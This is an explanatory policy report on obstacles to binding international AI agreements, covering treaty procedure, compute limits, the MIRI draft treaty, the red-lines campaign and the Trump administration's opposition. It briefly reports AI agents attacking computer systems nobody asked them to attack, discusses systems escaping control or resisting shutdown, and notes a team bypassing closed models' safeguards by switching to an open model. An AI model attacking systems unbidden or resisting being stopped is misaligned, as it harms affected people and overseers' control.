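# Binding international agreements on AI: what stands in the way, and what scientific cooperation can do

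## What a binding AI agreement is and what states have signed so far

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a treaty, or another instrument, by which states accept obligations under international law about how they develop or use AI. As of December 2026, no such agreement limits advanced AI among the major states, meaning those whose absence would defeat its purpose. These are first the United States and China, then Russia, the European Union (EU) and its members, the United Kingdom and India. The United States and China do have a limited dialogue. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November the talks had yet to take place, and neither government had made public who would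 staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls (national rules that restrict the sale of such technology abroad) unresolved.

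### How a state becomes bound

States make a treaty in stages, and a government can stop at any of them. First, negotiators settle a text. Governments then sign it to show that they approve of the text and intend to go further, but in most large treaties signing does not yet bind them to the rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about how treaties work, a signatory must still not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. A state that has signed becomes bound by ratifying the treaty, a domestic step that often involves a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and most treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. Two governments can instead agree that their signatures alone will bind them, so a pact between only the United States and China could bind both without a separate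 ratification step, although American law might still require the Senate's approval.

The first treaty on AI illustrates these stages. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU signed the same day, "subject to its conclusion at a later date", according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, the EU's governments approved the convention in April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly log. The EU took twenty months to move from signature to ratification, even though it was keen on the treaty and already had matching law.

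The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification, so if that came on 10 January 2027, the start date would be 1 May. A party can give notice of withdrawal on any day, without a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect under the same formula, three to four months later. The notice period hardly matters in a human rights treaty, but it would be a central term in a treaty that capped AI development, because a state could announce its exit in January and begin an unlimited training run in May.

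Leaders or ministers can adopt a declaration, pledge or joint statement without going through any of these stages. It creates political expectations, but a government that ignores it has broken its word, not the law. Whatever a text is called, it is binding only if the states meant to create legal obligations. Drafters show this intent mostly through their verbs (a treaty has "shall" where a declaration has "will" or "intend to") and through final clauses on ratification and exit, which a declaration doesn't need. A binding provision can still require less than many declarations promise. Article 13 of the Council of Europe convention, for example, is treaty law but only calls on the parties to enable controlled environments for testing AI, "as appropriate".

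Talks have to begin long before an agreement has a text. In official talks, which diplomats call track one, participants speak for their governments and can commit them. The US-China talks planned for November are track one. In track two dialogue, experts from rival countries, typically academics, retired officials and company researchers, meet unofficially, and nothing they say counts as policy. Track 1.5 dialogue adds serving officials in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas that their governments are free to disown later. Unofficial talks cannot produce a binding agreement, but they can produce a shared definition or a rough draft, and they can help each side learn what the other will not concede.

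### Why most proposals would limit compute

An agreement has to limit something that states can define and count. Most proposals would limit compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in number of chips. Dangerous capability is a more obvious target, but developers can measure it only after they have built the model, and the result depends on the tests they choose. Algorithms and data are also hard to limit, because people can carry algorithms across borders in their heads and copy data easily.

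A simple rule estimates the compute of a training run before it starts. Training the usual kind of language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to pass forward through the model and about four more to pass back, when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data thus takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

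The number of operations in a training run can be converted into a number of chips. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that over a long training run, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips for 100 days. The larger run above would need about 10,500 chips. Because newer chips are faster, analysts express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing power.

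Ten thousand chips fill a building and use a great deal of electricity, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a July 2026 report by a UN scientific panel on AI, cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover about 90% of that total. But the imbalance could also cause a dispute, because a cap on national stocks that left China room to grow might require the United States to switch chips off.

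Compute is only a proxy for the risks people worry about. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed FLOP ceiling permits stronger models every year unless someone keeps lowering it. A limit on training compute would also miss compute that a developer spends on running a finished model for longer or running many copies of it. These are good reasons to include a revision procedure in any agreement, but there is still no obviously better quantity to measure.

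### The Council of Europe convention

Each party to the convention must ensure that its public authorities, and private bodies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply throughout a system's life. Parties must have measures on transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and on accountability, discrimination, privacy and reliability. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also identify and reduce risks, with testing before first use where appropriate. The convention comes closest to setting a limit in Article 16, which requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban but lets it judge the outcome for itself.

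Very little of this affects the development of frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Article 3 excludes almost exactly the activities that an agreement on advanced AI would have to cover. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still conform to international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion covers most of what a laboratory does before release, including training.

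Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and the convention lets each party choose whether to apply its principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway declared it would apply the principles and Ukraine that it would take other measures. The EU will implement the convention only through its existing law, chiefly the AI Act, so ratification changed little for companies in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had more or less announced this at the signing, when she wrote, according to Eunews, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The Council of the European Union has also told the Commission not to discuss AI for national security at the parties' meetings, so the EU is unlikely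 to push to narrow the convention's exemption for such uses.

Each party oversees its own compliance through an independent domestic body that it appoints. Parties report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no international inspectorate and sets no penalty for a breach.

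Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 in late October. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Canada have signed, but China, Russia and India have not. Only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it. The Council of Europe logged Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October and had logged no further signatures or ratifications by 26 November. The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification counts towards those three.

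The two missing member-state ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. The other 27 are EU countries, and the EU has decided that it holds exclusive competence here and that only the Union should become a party, so France and Germany, for example, cannot help. Fourteen of the 19 have signed but not ratified, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so two more ratifications are realistic. Joining would be harder for China and India. Neither took part in drafting the text, so they can join only by invitation after the convention is in force, and the invitation needs the unanimous consent of the parties, which means any one party could keep them out.

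### Washington, Geneva and Shanghai in the summer of 2026

Three other initiatives held their main events within about three weeks of one another. None of them limits AI development, and they differ mostly in who their members are and what those members want.

Pax Silica is an American project to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina, joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement from the summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The practical work is modest so far. The State Department plans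 three grants or contracts of $1 million to $50 million each for a platform that would certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, with a pilot in Panama's ports.

On 6 and 7 July the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had set it up to follow through on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text on digital cooperation. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, alongside companies, academics and civil society. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. This is a discouraging sign for a UN treaty on AI risk, which governments would have to sign. It is weaker evidence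 about the US and Chinese governments in particular, because most UN members have no frontier developers to restrain.

The United States took part in Geneva at working level, and a White House science adviser spoke on its behalf about AI adoption and economic growth. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues also summarise an expert meeting held later that July under a rule of anonymity. Several participants called Geneva a glass half full, while others found it too abstract to lead anywhere obvious.

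Most recently, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the founding document a treaty, which is the normal way to create such a body. But the aims that Xinhua lists, to promote cooperation and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", are written in the language of a charter and set no limits on anything.

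The anonymous experts described WAICO as closer to an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, with no Western and few African participants. The claim about Africa looks weak, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African signatories, about a third of the total, along with twelve Asian ones and others including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. The criticism about commitments is stronger, and the same experts made a similar one about Pax Silica, which had published no framework or roadmap. Several also worried that the two groups together would harden a split into American and Chinese camps, though Kazakhstan has joined both.

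| Initiative | Legal form | Members | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | 21 signatories, 2 ratifications (late November 2026) | China, Russia, India |
| UN Global Dialogue | Forum for discussion | All 193 UN member states | None |
| WAICO | Agreement founding an organisation | 29 signatories (July 2026) | United States, EU, United Kingdom |
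| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | 24 signatories (June 2026) | China |

The UN's forum is the only one that includes both the United States and China, but it offers the least for states to sign. The two governments would have to create a binding limit on advanced AI almost from scratch, either between themselves or in a new negotiation.

### Three views of what to do next

Some researchers and campaigners want the major states to negotiate a binding agreement soon that sets real limits on advanced AI, because they think the danger is grave and that voluntary restraint will not last under competition. Their opponents think such an agreement is unachievable or would do more harm than good. A third group would start with non-binding commitments, channels for communicating about incidents, and joint scientific work, in the hope that these make a treaty possible later.

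Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether states in a race can hold back when each fears that the other will not. Another is verification, or how one party can check whether another is keeping an agreement. Chips can be counted in principle, but a government with something to hide will not help count them. Enforcement, meaning what happens to a party caught breaking the agreement, is a separate problem, and a hard one when the offender is a nuclear power. Procedure can also prevent an agreement. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any one state objects, and a national parliament can still refuse to ratify a treaty after negotiators have agreed on it.

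The case for starting small depends on whether declarations and shared science have led states to treaties. AI has only a few years of history on this, compared with decades in arms control and environmental diplomacy.

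## The case for a binding agreement

Most campaigners for a binding agreement want it for safety reasons. They think advanced AI could cause harm across borders, so governments need to restrain one another as well as themselves. China and many developing countries also call for global rules on AI, but mainly to secure access to the technology and a say in its governance.

### Why one country's restraint is not enough

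A pathogen designed with AI's help, or an AI system its developers could no longer shut down, would reach countries with strict AI laws as easily as countries with none. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this argument furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

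They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about an event without precedent, and most respondents gave lower figures. The argument still depends on them, because a government that put the risk at one in a million could accept every later step and still prefer to race.

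If the danger is real, one country cannot remove it by holding back on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too long, since Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as American ones, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

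Companies face the same problem. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued that a laboratory that stopped while its competitors carried on would fall behind without making anyone much safer, according to a summary by Fudan University. The company concluded that a pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. But each wrote its own, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, want governments to harmonise and strengthen them. A company that keeps such a promise while its rivals break theirs puts itself at a disadvantage. A treaty would change that if it obliged every side to slow down and let each see that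 the others were doing so.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote out a treaty article by article. It had a forerunner in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI version limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
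| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ceiling for new models is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers had already exceeded it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. There is a separate limit on further training because many of them are free to download, so governments can't recall them but might be able to stop anyone from upgrading them much. In the monitored band, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval, so a French laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need permission from both countries.

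The treaty would also cover any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then have to update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because, on optimistic assumptions, that many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

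Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban or control research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and methods of training across many scattered sites. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in proposing it.

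An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring. The head of that body could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is a weak point in the design, because the ceiling has to come down whenever algorithms improve in spite of the research ban, and either government could block a permanent reduction.

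Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that stayed out, and would act together to prevent those states from building ASI. A treaty cannot legally bind a state that has not joined it, so this part of the plan relies on pressure. States that joined could normally buy chips, though sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus. This resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections.

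The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a track record of solving the control problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections would risk leaking secrets. They also acknowledge that neither government was ready to agree to the halt in 2025, and they include a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

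### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The red lines campaign asks for less and has much wider support. According to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), more than 200 prominent people had signed when it began on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's session. They included ten Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and a former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the developer Z.ai.

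The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement. A red line is a ban on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories did not endorse a particular list, but the organisers give examples. Some would ban uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or keep running when people have lost control and want to stop them.

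The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid shared disasters, and they cite the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That is a real precedent, but it was easy to agree on because neither government had much reason to want the opposite. A ban on self-improving systems, by contrast, would restrict the laboratories' most valuable work. Like any limit on capability, it would also be harder to apply than a compute ceiling.

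The campaign has held six workshops in five countries, and the organisers report that the same six dangers came up at each, among them loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. They list the EU, the United Kingdom, India and Japan among the governments represented, but not the United States or China. The deadline is less than a month away, and states have not agreed on any red lines. The organisers had also described a more modest goal for the end of 2026, a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would open negotiations on a treaty.

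### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

Heads of AI companies have also asked governments to help them slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for changing course. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, he pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

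The speed-up also matters for the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they judged, at the time, that running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that if developers built a model able to automate much of AI research before a treaty started, the treaty would also have to control the model's use, which would require more invasive measures. If Amodei is right about 2026, a treaty that started now would need those measures.

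Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

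The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the September essay's publication, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were among those who backed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

Chinese officials and state media focused on what Amodei had written about China. He said that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering,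 confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, Castillo and Chan report. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Beijing's objection is partly rhetoric, but there is a real difficulty behind it. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and he would keep the controls that help preserve that lead. To China, that looks like being asked to stay second. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Under the MIRI draft, unlike Amodei's plan, China could normally buy AI chips once it had joined and accepted monitoring.

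The reply did not rule out talks. The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

### Rules for access and sovereignty

China's own proposals start with how AI is distributed among countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for respect for national sovereignty, a greater voice for developing countries and discussions within the UN framework, and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it backed multilateralism, open-source models and help for other countries to build their AI capacity, according to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*. This programme has an institution, the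 World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

The 2025 plan treats safety as secondary and discusses it in vague terms, such as a call for timely risk assessment. Just Security found that the American plan of the same month also ranked safety below economic goals, though it went into more detail. China may have become more concerned about safety since then. Castillo and Chan report that the head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But Chinese officials also vet models for conformity with socialist values, so "security" may include political control as well as the dangers that worry MIRI.

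Developing countries have their own reasons to support this approach, because computing power is so concentrated in the United States and China. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI argued in 2026 that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. Those concerns showed in the UN's six months of consultations before the Geneva dialogue, where governments, unlike most other groups, put capacity-building ahead of safety. In his opening speech in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries.

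Governments can rank other priorities above safety rules without opposing those rules. A health minister with no AI specialists and no data centre may think extinction is a serious risk and still ask for training and computers first, because the UN might deliver them.

### Support for "global rules" can hide a disagreement

Safety campaigners and developing states can support the same resolution in favour of global AI rules but want opposite things from the treaty. A government that wants access would probably ask for an end to export controls, help buying chips and a duty on rich countries to share models. Amodei wants tighter export controls, and the MIRI draft treaty would stop even member states from training stronger general-purpose models. It would also require a university in Nairobi with more than 16 H100s to declare them and accept inspection, although two other countries would govern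 the treaty. Kenya's government might reasonably see this as the kind of unequal arrangement that global rules were supposed to end.

States could still conceivably accept monitoring in return for chips and technical help. The MIRI draft contains the beginnings of such a bargain, but it mainly offers permission to buy chips, and many developing countries lack the money.

### What each version assumes about verification and enforcement

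The MIRI draft requires the most extensive verification. Scher and colleagues assume that governments can find almost every cluster of more than 16 chips and that inspectors can tell prohibited training from permitted use, although they expect finding clusters to become quite difficult below 100 chips. For enforcement, they rely on diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then on whatever other means countries have to disrupt a project. This assumes that the United States and China stay united against everyone else, because no stronger power could make either of them comply if it broke the treaty.

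The red lines organisers want national regulators to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit compliance. They assume that auditors can agree on tests for a forbidden behaviour and that governments will act against their own leading companies.

Amodei relies on evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. A deal with China would require comparable access to Chinese laboratories, and he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. Chip controls would limit how far China could get if it refused to cooperate or cheated.

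Rules for access depend on far fewer assumptions. Other states can easily see whether a government has funded a training programme or delivered computers, and a government that did not would mostly lose goodwill. A treaty that also limited frontier development would need inspections inside data centres, which states that put sovereignty first would find hard to accept.

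## The case against a binding agreement

The United States, whose signature would matter most, is also the most powerful opponent of a binding agreement. Donald Trump's administration rejects global AI rules on principle, and would probably do so even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly. Other opponents might accept good rules but expect rivals to cheat, or fear how an agency strong enough to stop them would use its power. Better verification would reduce concern about cheating but increase concern about the agency's power.

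### The Trump administration's argument

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He did not want to give up America's lead over China and argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the economic case in New Delhi in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He warned other governments not to repeat the history of nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance but went largely unused for decades. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that rules should be local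 because people in different countries need different things, and that international schemes were either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. He offered other governments American chips and models to run under their own control.

A common limit would also hurt the leader more than anyone else. If every country had to stop at the same level, the United States would lose its advantage while countries further behind could keep catching up. Trump applied this reasoning to cooperation as well, saying on 26 September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

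Trump thinks American law provides enough protection. The government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, he wrote on 14 September, and the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, also reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model. So the government can restrain an American developer without a treaty. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, added that Altman and Amodei could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Altman has since told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had done so before and would do so again.

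Trump took this position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised that with AI he would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was milder at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow it.

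This leaves room for some cooperation. The United States endorsed the non-binding Delhi Declaration at the summit where Kratsios spoke (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*), and in September it proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents. Trump has also claimed that China shares his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). That was an exaggeration, since Xi, standing next to him later that day, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But neither the United States nor China lent support when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures that month (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

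Trump's argument depends heavily on the size of the American lead. If the United States is ahead "by a lot", as he says, it could slow down somewhat and stay ahead, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. If the lead is small, slowing down is riskier, but so is relying on winning. The claim about national law has a clearer weakness. American prosecutors have little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and they usually act after someone has broken the law. The national framework that Kratsios described in Delhi would protect children, intellectual property and workers and prevent censorship, but he did not mention AI systems that escape their developers' control.

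### The arms control sceptic's argument

Someone could share all of MIRI's fears about superintelligence and still think a treaty would make things worse. Sceptics point out that states have tended to give up weapons they have little use for and keep the ones they expect to decide wars. The nuclear treaties of the Cold War fit this pattern, because they capped arsenals that could already destroy the other side several times over, so neither superpower gave up anything decisive. A government that stopped developing AI now would be giving up a possible advantage before anyone knew how large it was. Inspections might not make a treaty workable either, because the access that exposes cheating can also expose military secrets.

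A binding agreement also carries the danger that only one side complies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

An AI treaty might be just as easy to cheat on. The 2,900 H100 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations would draw roughly four megawatts with cooling and other equipment, which would hardly stand out on an industrial estate. A government that hid these chips could train a new model with ten times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow a rival that complied.

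American sceptics add that the United States would find it harder than China to hide violations. Employees of American companies talk to journalists and sue their employers, while the Chinese government has far more control over what Chinese companies disclose. A Chinese sceptic could reply that treaties do not restrain the United States for long, since it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

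This is a stronger argument than the administration's, because it does not depend on the risks being small. Amodei accepts part of it, which is one reason he rejects a complete halt. But the argument about cheating depends on the assumption that inspectors would miss those 2,900 chips. The argument from history also depends on AI being a weapon that obeys its owner, and governments have less reason to keep a weapon that might act against them.

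### The danger of a global enforcer

An agency able to stop a secret training run anywhere would have to track the world's chips, enter private data centres and order people to switch machines off. Liberals who distrust concentrated power would object to it even if its first directors were honest, because later directors could use the same powers to decide who may build AI and what it may tell people. A developer who disagreed could not escape the agency's control by moving to another country.

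MIRI's draft agreement would give the Chinese government, which already vets models at home for political conformity, a say over training runs in France. The draft's restrictions on research into better algorithms would also require governments to police what computer scientists work on and publish.

The same draft would protect companies that already have strong models. They could keep offering models above its limit while nobody could train a new one, so they might face no new competitor at that level for decades. Scher and colleagues accept large drawbacks to avoid extinction, and this would be one of them.

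Kratsios made a broader version of the objection in Delhi. He argued that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that a few well-funded companies, including Altman's and Amodei's, could most easily meet the testing and verification rules that the two men want.

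Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council on 23 September that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open Chinese model. This is only one incident, but it shows that safety restrictions can hinder defence against an attack.

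Pakistan warned at the same meeting that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". For a country that buys its chips abroad, an international licensing body could have much the same effect as American export controls.

The objection that a binding agreement could enable tyranny is strong against a body that licenses and polices all advanced AI, but much weaker against a narrow treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation, but they cannot close a reactor or punish a government. An AI agency with similarly limited powers would be hard to use for tyranny, but it would also do less to stop anyone determined to cheat.

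A world without a treaty could also concentrate power. If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins, one country or company could end up with far more power than any inspectorate. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named concentration of power as one of three threats that call for international cooperation, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). National control carries this danger too. Trump claimed criminal and regulatory power over AI companies in the same post in which he attacked Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown.

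### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Opponents of a treaty still need some way to stop a reckless bid for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and it relies on threats where a treaty would rely on promises. The argument goes like this:

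1. A rival close to superintelligence threatens a state's survival whatever happens next. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else.
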